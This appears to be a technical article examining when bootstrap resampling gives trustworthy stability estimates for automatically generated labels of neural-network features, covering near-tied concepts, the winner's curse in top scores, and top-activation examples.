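# When bootstrap uncertainty estimates for feature labels can be trusted

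## How a feature gets its label and how a bootstrap scores it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns features. A feature may be a single neuron, a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, or one unit of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. A feature has an activation value for each input, such as a photograph or a passage of text. Researchers want to know what makes that value high, and they record the answer as a label, which may be a concept such as "dog" or a short description.

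A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so software does most of the labeling. It works from a limited sample of inputs, and a different sample might have produced a different label. An obvious check is to resample the inputs, repeat the labeling and count how often the same label returns. This check uses the bootstrap, a statistical method with a long record of success and some well-understood failures. It is less obvious what the count measures, even when a label looks safe because it returns in 90 of 100 resamples.

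### Choosing the highest-scoring concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set the pattern for automatic labeling in image networks. The researcher runs the network on a probing dataset, which is the collection of n inputs used to study the feature, and fixes a concept set, the list of candidate labels. For each concept the software computes a similarity score, a number for how well the concept matches the feature's activations. The highest score wins. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the rule as

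$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D)$$

where f is the feature, C the concept set and D the probing dataset. The hat over "sim" marks an estimate: the score on these n inputs, which differs somewhat from the score over all the inputs the dataset stands for.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The probing dataset has six photographs: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature is a neuron that responds to pets, and the concept set is "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal". Suppose the six activations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the neuron counts as active above 0.5. It is then active on the first three photographs.

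Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or neither is. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs with both the concept and an active neuron, divided by the number with at least one of them. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

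| Concept | Accuracy | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| cat | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |

"Pet" has the highest accuracy and IoU. It ties with "dog" on AUROC because the two dogs have the highest activations, and "animal" has no AUROC because every photograph shows an animal. Accuracy ranks "cat" above "animal", while IoU reverses that order. The label therefore depends partly on the choice of score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by damaging the concept data, for instance by deleting half of a concept's positive examples at random, and checking whether the score fell. Five metrics passed every check, including IoU but not accuracy or AUROC.

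Real concept sets are much longer. Bau and colleagues scored each unit against 1,197 visual concepts, pixel by pixel, on images that people had annotated. They counted a unit as active only in the top 0.5 percent of image locations and accepted it as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. When several concepts passed for one unit, they kept the top-ranked one. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in a common space, to estimate how well each phrase fits each image, so any word list can serve as a concept set. Yan and colleagues ran it with 20,000 English words. A list that long contains many near-synonyms, so the top-scoring word may lead the runner-up by very little.

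### Labels written by a language model

A second approach, used for features of language models, doesn't use the list. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Software collects the passages on which a neuron activates most strongly, and an explainer model, here GPT-4, writes a short description based on them. A scorer model then uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be at each word of some text, without access to the actual activations. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8.

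Later pipelines vary each step. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each feature. They replaced the correlation with tests that need less compute. In "detection", the scorer sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not, and in "fuzzing", it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. They also found that an explainer that sees only the strongest examples tends to describe them crisply but miss the feature's weaker activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore mixes up to ten top examples with five from each quartile of the activation range. Its scorer judges up to 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature, taken from separate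 articles, and the score is AUROC. Using separate articles guards against overfitting, because a description tends to fit the passages it was based on better than new ones.

Repeated free-text labels are hard to count because two runs rarely produce the same sentence. The researcher needs a rule for when two descriptions are the same label. If a pipeline generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the best score, the label is again chosen by taking a maximum.

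### The bootstrap, and why it works for a mean

A researcher usually has one dataset and wants to know how much a result would vary across other datasets of the same size. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) proposed a way to estimate this without collecting more data. The researcher draws n observations at random, with replacement, from the n available, recomputes the result, and repeats the process many times. Each resample repeats some observations and, when n is large, omits about 37 percent of them. *Recent Developments in Bootstrap Methodology* (Davison, Hinkley and Young, 2003) divides the method into two ideas. An estimated distribution, here the dataset itself, replaces the unknown population, and computer simulation is used instead of algebra.

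The standard case in which the bootstrap works is the mean of a sample. If 400 activation values have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the means of repeated datasets of that size would scatter around the true mean with a standard error of about 0.20/√400, or 0.01. The means of the bootstrap resamples scatter around 0.30, also with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The resamples reproduce the typical size of the error because the gap between resample and sample behaves like the gap between sample and population. This is enough to put a margin of error around 0.30, although the resamples cannot reveal the true mean.

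Davison and colleagues checked the coverage of such margins, which is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated datasets. They simulated 20,000 datasets of 20 observations each from a skewed distribution. One-sided intervals that should have contained the true mean 5 percent of the time did so 6.6 percent of the time with the bootstrap and 11.3 percent with the textbook normal approximation. At a target of 95 percent, the two methods had nearly the same coverage, 97.4 percent for the bootstrap and 97.8 percent for the normal approximation.

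Statisticians call a bootstrap consistent when its estimated distribution approaches the true sampling distribution as n grows. For a mean, let $T_n = \sqrt{n}(\bar{X} - \mu)$ be the scaled error of the sample mean and $T_n^* = \sqrt{n}(\bar{X}^* - \bar{X})$ its counterpart in a resample. Consistency requires that, for every x,

$$P(T_n^* \le x \mid \text{data}) - P(T_n \le x) \to 0$$

in probability. An inconsistent bootstrap may stay wrong however much data the researcher collects.

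The original, or naive, bootstrap draws n observations with replacement from a dataset of n. Two variants draw only m observations, where m is less than n. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws them with replacement. Subsampling draws them without replacement, so each subsample is a genuine sample of size m from the population, with no artificial duplicates. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997) analyzed both variants in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*. The theory lets m grow with n while m/n shrinks toward zero. Results from m observations are noisier than results from n. For a mean, multiplying the spread by √(m/n) corrects for this, but a label is a word and can't be rescaled. The frequency of "dog" among subsamples of 500 inputs therefore mainly describes how often datasets of 500 inputs produce that label.

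### Counting labels across resamples

Yan and colleagues set out the label-frequency procedure in three steps. Draw K resamples of the probing dataset with replacement. Run the entire labeling pipeline on each and record its label $\hat{c}_i$. Then compute, for every concept c,

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(\hat{c}_i = c),$$

the share of resamples in which c won. They used K = 100, and they go on to gather the most frequent labels into a set with a stated coverage guarantee, a method they call Bootstrap Explanation. The counting is cheap, because an input's activation is the same in every resample and the network has to process each input only once.

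If "pet" is taken off the list of labels for the pets neuron, "dog" has the highest IoU at 0.67, followed by "animal" at 0.50 and "cat" at 0.33. Drawing six times with replacement from the six photographs has 46,656 equally likely outcomes. "Dog" alone has the highest IoU in 55 percent of them, and "cat" and "animal" each do in about 16.5 percent. The remaining 12 percent are ties or resamples with no pet in them. A researcher would report "dog" with a label frequency near 55 percent.

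Two sample sizes affect that figure, the number of resamples K and the number of inputs n. A larger K makes the estimate of the bootstrap frequency more precise. With K = 100, a frequency of 90 percent has a simulation error of about 3 percentage points, and 10,000 resamples would cut this to 0.3. The number of inputs affects how well the dataset represents the population, and raising K does not improve this because it adds no inputs.

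A more serious difficulty is that a label does not respond to data as a mean does. Replacing one input among 1,000 changes an accuracy score by at most 0.001. It usually leaves the winning label unchanged, but if two labels are nearly tied, it can switch the winner. Suppose "dog" matches the feature on 912 inputs and "wolf" on 911. Swapping one input that only "dog" gets right for one that only "wolf" gets right makes the totals 911 and 912, so the label becomes "wolf". Yan and colleagues show something similar on a real network. As they enlarged the probing dataset from 100 images to 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000, CLIP-Dissect labeled one neuron "python", then "sculpture", then "reptiles", then "python" again.

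Because of this jump, the bootstrap's success for means does not automatically carry over to a feature's label, which is the concept ranked first. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, studied the same procedure for league tables of hospitals and lists of influential genes, where analysts rank many estimated scores and then resample to see how firm the ranking is. Under mild conditions, the bootstrap is consistent for each individual score, but it is in general inconsistent for the ranks because of tied or nearly tied scores.

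### What "90 percent stable" could mean

A reader who meets a label with a frequency of 90 percent may take the number in at least three ways.

Label frequency is an estimate of a replication probability, the chance that a fresh probing dataset of the same size and from the same source would yield the same label. Anyone with a large pool of inputs can estimate this probability more directly by splitting the pool into separate datasets and labeling the feature on each. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) redrew the example passages for features of two language models and found that a feature's simulation score on one draw scarcely predicted its score on another. The reliability coefficient, which is 1 for perfect consistency, was slightly below zero for both models. The experiment tested scores rather than labels, but the same noise affects any pipeline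 that picks labels by score.

The number can also be mistaken for the chance that the label is the best concept in the set, meaning the one with the highest score over the whole population of inputs. Whether a given feature's label is the best is a fixed fact, so a probability must refer either to how often a method is right over repeated datasets or to a Bayesian analysis with explicit prior beliefs. This probability can also differ a good deal from the replication probability. If two concepts are almost level and well ahead of the rest, the better one may win in only slightly more than half of all fresh datasets, even though it is the best in the set. Judging whether the winner is the best requires comparing its lead with a margin of error that holds for all candidates at once. When the score is accuracy, a bound that Yan and colleagues derive gives a margin of about 0.023 with 1,000 concepts,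 10,000 inputs and 95 percent confidence. A lead of more than twice that margin settles which concept is best, while a smaller lead is inconclusive under this rather conservative bound.

Most readers probably care whether the label truly describes the feature, which no amount of resampling from the same pipeline can establish. Suppose the dataset for the pets neuron grew to 6,000 photographs in the same proportions, with "pet" still missing from the list of concepts. "Dog" would win in practically every resample and on practically every fresh dataset. It is the best concept available, but the neuron also responds to cats. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a concept that is missing from its annotated images. Yan and colleagues imagine a more dangerous case, in which a chest X-ray model has a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to markings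 specific to a hospital. If the markings and the disease occur together throughout the probing dataset, they also occur together in nearly every resample.

Evidence that a label is true has to come from outside the bootstrap. One source is features whose meaning is known in advance. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, labeled the output neurons of three image classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class. Their AUROC-based method named the right class for 73 to 87 percent of the neurons, and Network Dissection did so for 19 to 20 percent. Label frequency measures only how consistently a method picks the same label across resamples, so it could have been high for Network Dissection even though about four in five of its labels were wrong. But AUROC failed in the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, which suggests that neither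 test settles which score is best in general. Known answers are also rare for hidden features, which are the ones researchers most want to label.

For written descriptions, the usual substitute is the scorer's rating, which can also be high for the wrong reasons. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 features and found that the pattern of marks alone was enough to predict most of the answers. On 500 held-out features, a rule that did not use the description reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages) of 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models that read it. Even a description that scores well for the right reasons may capture only a correlation in the texts at hand and fail on other kinds of text, as OpenAI cautioned about its own method.

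## Why label frequency misleads when two concepts nearly tie

Label frequency can be a poor estimate of the replication probability when the top concepts nearly tie, and an exact tie shows the problem most clearly. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" fit a feature equally well over the whole population of inputs. If the score is accuracy, only the inputs that one concept gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If a probing dataset contains 100 such inputs, each concept is right on 50 of them on average, and either label is equally likely to score higher on a fresh dataset. But a particular dataset may split 58 to 42 in favor of "dog". Its resamples center on 58 to 42 rather than 50 to 50, so "dog" scores higher in about 94 percent of them. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, occurs in about 13 percent of datasets.

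In this example, the lead of "dog" varies across resamples about as much as it would across fresh datasets, so the bootstrap still measures the spread correctly, as it did for the mean of 400 activation values. But the label depends on whether the lead is above zero, and the resamples center on the observed lead of 16 instead of the true lead of zero. With a mean, a researcher can subtract the center and keep only the spread, but a count of how often each word wins can't be corrected this way.

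### What the naive bootstrap estimates at a tie

Statisticians have known about this failure since at least 1993, when *On the inconsistency of bootstrap distribution estimators* (Hall, Härdle and Simar) identified ties among ranked parameters as a case in which the bootstrap is inconsistent. Hall and Miller later worked out what the bootstrap estimates instead.

Their theorem concerns p candidates with true scores θ₁ to θₚ. The estimate of each score has a roughly normal error with standard deviation σⱼ/√n. They measure the gap between candidates j and k on the scale of that error:

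$$\omega_{jk} = \sqrt{n}\,(\theta_k - \theta_j)$$

On a fresh dataset, when n is large, the rank of candidate j behaves like

$$R_j = 1 + \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbf{1}(\sigma_j N_j \le \sigma_k N_k + \omega_{jk}),$$

where the N's are independent standard normal errors. The sum counts the rivals that finish ahead of j. In a resample, the rank follows the same formula with each gap ω_jk replaced by

$$\omega_{jk} + \sigma_k Z_k - \sigma_j Z_j.$$

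The Z's are the standardized errors of the original dataset. They are the same in every resample, so drawing more resamples does not average them out. In effect, the bootstrap uses the observed gap in place of the true one.

The substitution is harmless when the true scores are fixed and all different. The gaps ω then grow with √n and become much larger than the Z's, so both the sample and its resamples give the correct rank with probability approaching 1. Hall and Miller simulated ten candidates whose means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and the naive bootstrap worked well, with intervals that narrowed as n grew.

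At an exact tie, ω is zero at every sample size. A larger dataset shrinks the error in each score and the scatter of the resamples by the same factor, so the Z's matter as much as before. The bootstrap probability then converges in distribution but not in probability, and its limit is random. Two researchers with separate, very large datasets can therefore obtain very different label frequencies for the same feature. The same happens when the true gap is about the size of the sampling error, although if the gap is fixed, enough extra data will separate the two concepts.

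Hall and Miller illustrate the effect with five tied candidates. Across fresh datasets, each candidate's rank has an average of 3 and a variance of 2. They then suppose that in the original dataset the first candidate's score was one standard error too high, while the other four scores had no error. In resamples of that dataset, the first candidate's rank has an average of 1.95 and a variance of 1.4, so the bootstrap places it too near the top and understates how much its rank varies. The label depends on which candidate ranks highest. By the same formula, this candidate does so in about 49 percent of resamples, compared with 20 percent of fresh datasets.

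The theorem also shows that the bootstrap identifies in the limit which ranks are possible, even though its probabilities are wrong. If three concepts tie for first place and the rest are far behind, the resamples place each of the three in first, second and third place, and none of them lower. The set of labels that appear is therefore more trustworthy than their percentages. With a finite number of resamples, a possible label can still fail to appear. When two concepts tie exactly, all 100 resamples return the same label in about 2 percent of datasets.

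### The two-concept case, step by step

When there are only two serious candidates, the theorem reduces to a short calculation. Hall and Miller give a formula for comparing two candidates, and this section applies it to label frequency. The application and its numbers were worked out for this report and have not been published.

Let A be the better concept and B the worse one. The standardized gap h is the true difference between their scores divided by the standard error of the estimated difference. Hall and Miller's theorem assumes that each candidate has its own independent data, as separate hospitals do, but concept scores all come from the same inputs. Sharing inputs is not a problem for a single pair, because the standard error of the difference already accounts for it.

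The observed difference, in units of its standard error, is approximately h + Z, where Z is standard normal. A wins on a fresh dataset when this is positive, so the replication probability of label A is

$$P(h + Z > 0) = \Phi(h),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Now fix the dataset, and with it Z. Resampling adds a new error Z*, so the difference in a resample is about h + Z + Z*. The label frequency of A is the share of resamples in which this is positive:

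$$P(h + Z + Z^* > 0 \mid Z) = \Phi(h + Z).$$

The researcher wants the replication probability of A, Φ(h), but the label frequency is Φ(h + Z). The frequency is too high in the half of datasets where Z is positive and too low in the other half. These errors do not cancel on average, because a frequency near 100 percent can fall much further than it can rise. Over repeated datasets, Z and Z* together have a variance of 2, so the average frequency is Φ(h/√2).

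| Standardized gap h | Replication probability of A | Average label frequency of A | Range of A's frequency in the middle 90 percent of datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.26 to 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.64 to 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.983 | 0.91 to nearly 1 |

At an exact tie, the frequency of A is Φ(Z), which is uniform between 0 and 1, although the true replication probability is always 50 percent. Researchers report the frequency of the leading label, which is uniform between 50 and 100 percent. It averages 75 percent and exceeds 90 percent in one dataset in five and 95 percent in one in ten. A label reported as "90 percent stable" may therefore have only a 50 percent chance of recurring in a fresh dataset.

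When one concept is clearly better, the usual error is instead to understate replication. With h = 2, fresh datasets return label A 97.7 percent of the time, but its label frequency reaches 95 percent in only 64 percent of datasets. A researcher who discards labels below that threshold would lose about a third of such features. Label frequency therefore does not consistently overstate or understate replication, and the researcher cannot tell from the frequency alone which error has occurred, because h is unknown.

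### Reading the frequency as a p-value

The label frequency is more useful for testing the hypothesis that A is no better than B. The one-sided p-value is the chance of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the two were exactly tied. For an observed standardized lead of h + Z, this is 1 − Φ(h + Z), which is one minus the label frequency of A. A frequency of 95 percent therefore corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

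This reading limits the error rate, because the worse concept B reaches a frequency of 95 percent in at most about 5 percent of datasets, whatever the true gap. B reaches that frequency only if Z is below −(h + 1.645), which has a probability of Φ(−h − 1.645). That probability is 5 percent when the gap is negligible and 0.4 percent when h = 1. The limit is approximate because it assumes normal errors and enough resamples to estimate the frequency well.

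The usual cautions about p-values apply. In a Bayesian analysis, a frequency of 95 percent would be the probability that A is the better concept if every possible gap were assumed equally plausible beforehand, but this is a poor assumption when near-ties are common in the concept list. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of errors among the labels that pass. If 300 of 1,000 features have two exactly tied leaders, about 30 of those 300 would pass a 95 percent threshold, and the choice between the leaders would be arbitrary for those 30.

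### With many candidates

A real pipeline compares hundreds or thousands of concepts, and different resamples may select many different ones as the label. If ten concepts tie for the top, their label frequencies average 10 percent. A concept can therefore have a low frequency even when no other concept in the set is better.

Hall and Miller also analyze a long list of candidates whose true scores fall in small, equal steps. Suppose each step is 0.05 of the standard error of a difference. Their formula then gives the best candidate an average rank of about 8 on fresh datasets, because so many rivals are close enough to overtake it by luck. In resamples, its rank averages about 11 over repeated datasets, because resampling adds a second round of error to the error already in each dataset. Hall and Miller say that bootstrap ranks generally have the right order of magnitude but the wrong multiplier.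 They found similar instability in a dataset with 6,319 genes and only 30 observations. They would expect the top gene to fall outside the top twenty if the experiment were repeated, even if its measured association were just as strong.

Near ties are a bigger problem for confidence intervals for ranks. The obvious method takes the middle 95 percent of a candidate's ranks across resamples. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, warned that common bootstrap intervals like this may fall short of their stated coverage when candidates tie or nearly tie. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) measured the shortfall in simulations based on a survey of which party 234 people in Melbourne, Australia, supported. With seven equally popular parties, the nominal 95 percent interval covered the first party's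 true rank only 71 to 74 percent of the time, and doubling the sample did not help. In further simulations with up to 50 equally popular options, coverage fell toward zero.

According to the same paper, *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) showed that the naive intervals fail under ties unless there are only two candidates. This exception fits the p-value reading. With two candidates, the interval leaves out a rank only when nearly all the resamples agree, and at a tie this happens in about 5 percent of datasets, as it should. With many tied candidates, a moderately unlucky dataset is enough to keep one of them out of first place in almost every resample, even though that candidate could easily come first in fresh data. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) found that joint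 bootstrap intervals for all the ranks also missed their stated level unless the true values were very far apart, and it advises against bootstrap-based methods for inference on ranks.

Label frequency can still help check whether a dominant label is really the best in the set. A concept that wins 95 percent of resamples outright beats the runner-up in at least 95 percent of them. Its lead over the runner-up therefore has a one-sided p-value of at most about 0.05, or 0.10 in a two-sided test. Gutmann and Maymin (1987) proved in *Is the Selected Population the Best?* that, for independent normal scores with equal variances, a researcher may declare the winner best whenever a two-sided test against the runner-up rejects equality, without testing the other candidates. The risk of a false declaration is greatest when two candidates tie and all the others are far below, so additional contenders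 do not increase it beyond the two-candidate case. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) states the same rule as a one-sided test at half the permitted error rate.

Applied to labels, this result implies that a 95 percent threshold leads to wrongly declaring a single best concept in at most about 10 percent of datasets, however long the concept list. Raising the threshold to 97.5 percent lowers the limit to 5 percent. Concept scores are not independent, but *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) extends the procedure to correlated scores with unequal variances. A two-sided test on a single pair is again enough, and a label that beats every rival in 95 percent of resamples would pass that test at the 10 percent level, whichever pair the test used.

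A high frequency is therefore decent evidence for a label, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. The assumption that errors are normally distributed is most doubtful for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, a dataset of 10,000 inputs contains about ten examples, and scores that depend on those examples can be erratic. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept this rare, the errors of AUROC and recall (the share of a concept's examples on which the neuron is active) shrank much more slowly than those of accuracy, precision or IoU.

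### Why long concept lists produce near-ties

Near-synonyms make near-ties likely because they apply to almost the same inputs. With accuracy as the score, let d be the number of inputs on which two concepts disagree, and let s be the share of those on which the better concept matches the feature. When d is a small part of the dataset, the standardized gap is approximately

$$h \approx (2s - 1)\sqrt{d}.$$

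Suppose "sofa" and "couch" disagree on 40 of 10,000 images, and "couch" matches the feature on 55 percent of those 40. Then h, the true difference between their scores divided by its standard error, is only 0.63. "Couch" would win on 74 percent of fresh datasets, and on average it would beat "sofa" in 67 percent of bootstrap resamples. Raising h to 2 would take about 100,000 images. By comparison, "couch" and "lamp" might disagree on 1,000 of the original 10,000 images, with "couch" matching on 60 percent of those. Then h is 6.3, and "couch" is almost certain to win. The standard error is smaller for synonyms because their scores share most of their noise, but the true difference between the scores usually shrinks even more.

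A longer concept list allows finer descriptions but also contains many more pairs like "sofa" and "couch". When Yan and colleagues varied the size of the probing dataset, one neuron received the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". These words differ in meaning but probably fit many of the same images. A switch from "slogan" to "signage" matters much less to a reader than a switch from "python" to "sculpture", but label frequency counts both as complete disagreement.

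A natural response is to group synonyms and count how often any member of a group wins. The argument for this, and its limits, come from the arithmetic above, not from a published experiment. Suppose "couch" wins 48 of 100 resamples, "sofa" 37 and "lamp" 15. The combined label "couch or sofa" then wins 85 percent of the time. This count depends on the gap between the group and the best label outside it, so the near-tie inside the group no longer affects it. If "couch" and "sofa" are exactly tied but both are three standard errors ahead of "lamp", the frequency of "couch" alone could be almost anything, while the group's frequency will usually be above 90 percent.

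Grouping can only raise a frequency, because a group wins whenever any of its members does. A researcher who sees which labels alternate as the winner and then merges them can make almost any feature look stable. To avoid this, the researcher has to fix the groups before resampling, for instance from a dictionary or from how often two concepts apply to the same inputs in a separate dataset. The groups also have to be narrow, because a group containing every object in the list would win nearly every resample but provide almost no information about the feature.

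Large groups have another advantage, since each member is another chance to get the highest score. If three concepts fit equally well and have independent errors, a group containing two of them wins on two-thirds of fresh datasets. The advantage is small for true synonyms, whose scores rise and fall together, and larger for loose groups such as "animals". Choosing one representative word for each group before scoring removes this advantage.

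Shortening the list does little to narrow the other safeguard, the margin of error that holds for all concepts at once. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, their bound ignores relations between concepts, so it counts "sofa" and "couch" as two separate chances of error. But the margin depends on the number of concepts only through its logarithm. For accuracy, with 10,000 inputs and 95 percent confidence, replacing 20,000 words with 5,000 representatives narrows it from 0.026 to 0.025. Grouping also doesn't resolve a near-tie between concepts with different meanings. If "dog" and "wolf" nearly tie, merging them hides a distinction the reader may care about, but if they stay separate, the label frequency depends largely on which inputs happened to be in the dataset.

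## Top scores, top examples and tuned thresholds as further points of failure

The bootstrap can be unreliable even when one concept is clearly the best label for a feature, because other steps in the labeling pipeline respond less smoothly to data than a mean does. These steps include reporting the best concept's score, collecting the inputs with the strongest activations, and setting the threshold above which the feature counts as active.

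### The winning score is too high

The highest score usually belongs to a concept whose sampling error was positive, so it tends to overstate how well that concept fits. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If two concepts fit equally well and have independent, normal errors, the higher score exceeds their true score by 0.56 standard errors on average. The excess is 1.54 standard errors for 10 such concepts and 3.24 for 1,000.

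A meaningless label can therefore have a fairly high score. Suppose a feature is unrelated to all 1,000 candidate concepts, and each concept occurs in 50 of 10,000 inputs. Every true AUROC is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04, yet the highest of the 1,000 scores averages about 0.63. If each concept occurs in only 10 inputs, the highest score averages almost 0.8. These averages assume independent errors and are lower when concepts overlap. If the concepts are equally good and their errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the amount by which the highest score exceeds the true value is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten near-synonyms with a correlation of 0.99, that amount averages only 0.15 standard errors. Synonyms therefore add little to the score, though they make the label unstable, and most of the inflation comes from testing many unrelated concepts.

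In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study this bias in experiments where a company tries several treatments and adopts the one with the best average. They separate how far the winner's score exceeds the best candidate's true value from how far it exceeds the winner's own true value. The two differ by the loss from choosing a worse candidate. The second matters more for a label, because a reader wants to know how well the named concept fits. With two independent concepts and a standardized gap of 1, the winning score exceeds the better concept's true score by 0.12 standard errors on average, and the winner's own true score by 0.34. At a gap of 2, these fall to 0.01 and 0.08, so the bias is small once one concept is clearly ahead.

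An ordinary margin of error around the winning score doesn't account for the fact that the score was selected for being the highest. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 datasets and put the usual 90 percent interval around the highest estimate in each. When the candidates did not differ at all, the interval contained the winner's true value in fewer than 1 percent of datasets. That figure rose to 78 percent with medium differences and 89 percent with large ones. In another simulation, one candidate was four standard errors better than all the others. The interval contained the winner's true value in 94 percent of the datasets where that candidate won, and in none of the datasets where another candidate won. For labels, this would mean that the reported score is least trustworthy when the label is wrong.

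One-sided bounds have the same weakness. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) considers clinical trials in which researchers look for the group of patients that benefits most. If m groups tie for the largest benefit, a naive lower bound with nominal confidence 1 − α has true coverage of only (1 − α)^m. At a nominal 95 percent, true coverage is 90 percent for two tied groups and 60 percent for ten.

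A researcher might try to measure the bias with the bootstrap, by checking how far the highest score in each resample exceeds the highest score in the original dataset. This underestimates it. Let two concepts have the same true score θ, let Z₁ and Z₂ be the scaled errors of their scores in the original dataset, and let Z₁* and Z₂* be the errors that resampling adds. For large n, the error of the highest score behaves like

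$$\sqrt{n}\,\{\max(\hat\theta_1, \hat\theta_2) - \theta\} \approx \max(Z_1, Z_2),$$

while its bootstrap version behaves like

$$\sqrt{n}\,\{\max(\hat\theta_1^*, \hat\theta_2^*) - \max(\hat\theta_1, \hat\theta_2)\} \approx \max(Z_1 + Z_1^*,\, Z_2 + Z_2^*) - \max(Z_1, Z_2),$$

with Z₁ and Z₂ held fixed. The two distributions match only if Z₁ and Z₂ happen to be equal. If Z₁ is far above Z₂, the bootstrap version reduces to Z₁*, which averages zero, and the resamples show no bias at all.

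The bootstrap on average underestimates the upward bias in the top score when tied concepts are independent and have equal standard errors. Each resampled score contains error from both the original sampling and the resampling, so the highest of 1,000 tied scores in a resample lies on average √2 × 3.24, or 4.58, standard errors above the truth. The highest score in the original dataset lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the truth, which is the real bias. The bootstrap estimates this bias as the difference, 1.34 standard errors, or about 41 percent of its real size. For two tied concepts, it estimates 0.23 standard errors instead of 0.56.

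Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved a general rule behind this failure. When the underlying estimates have normal errors in the limit, the standard bootstrap is consistent for a function of them if and only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The maximum of two scores, a and b, is not differentiable where they are equal. It equals (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, so this is the same failure Bickel and colleagues had already described for an absolute value at zero. A lemma in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* (2024) covers any number of candidates and shows that only those tied for the top affect the limit. A thousand poor concepts therefore do not affect the result in a very large dataset with one clear winner, but in a dataset of ordinary size some of them may still score close enough to the top to matter.

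This problem is harder to fix than to diagnose. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Bootstrap confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for extrema of parameters*, note that the m-out-of-n bootstrap also has significant difficulty with a maximum, although valid intervals for the top-scoring label's score exist. The simplest precaution is to choose the label on one set of inputs and score it on another.

### Descriptions written from the strongest activations

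A pipeline that shows a language model the passages with the highest activations relies on the extremes of the sample. A naive resample contains the single top input with probability

$$1 - (1 - 1/n)^n \approx 0.632,$$

and a subsample of half the inputs contains it with probability 0.5. Both figures are the same for a clean detector of dogs and for a feature that responds to nothing in particular. If a top example returns in 63 percent of resamples, that says something about resampling and nothing about the feature.

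Bickel and Freedman used the sample maximum as a counterexample to the bootstrap in 1981, and *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* works through a simple version. Suppose n observations are drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown upper limit θ. The largest observation always falls short of θ, and when n is large, n times the shortfall has approximately an exponential distribution with mean θ. With θ = 1 and 1,000 observations, the average shortfall is about 0.001.

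The bootstrap replaces θ with the largest observation in the dataset and measures how far the largest observation in each resample falls below it. The gap is zero in 63 percent of resamples, because they include the dataset's largest observation. In another 23 percent the largest value is the dataset's second-largest observation, and in 9 percent it is the third-largest. The bootstrap distribution is therefore concentrated on a few values, while the true distribution is smooth, and the probabilities of those values stay about the same however large the dataset becomes. Activations often have no fixed upper limit, but Bickel and colleagues show that the bootstrap of a maximum is also inconsistent for unbounded distributions. Any pipeline that rescales a feature's activations by the largest observed activation has the same problem.

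An explainer model's prompt usually contains several top passages, but this helps less than one might expect. If the prompt has room for ten, a naive resample fills it with between six and seven different passages on average, because some are repeated. Only about 1 percent of resamples contain all of the original top ten. These changes make the description vary, but the variation poorly matches that between fresh datasets. Two fresh datasets from a large corpus would probably share none of their top passages, whereas two resamples both contain any given passage from the original top ten 40 percent of the time.

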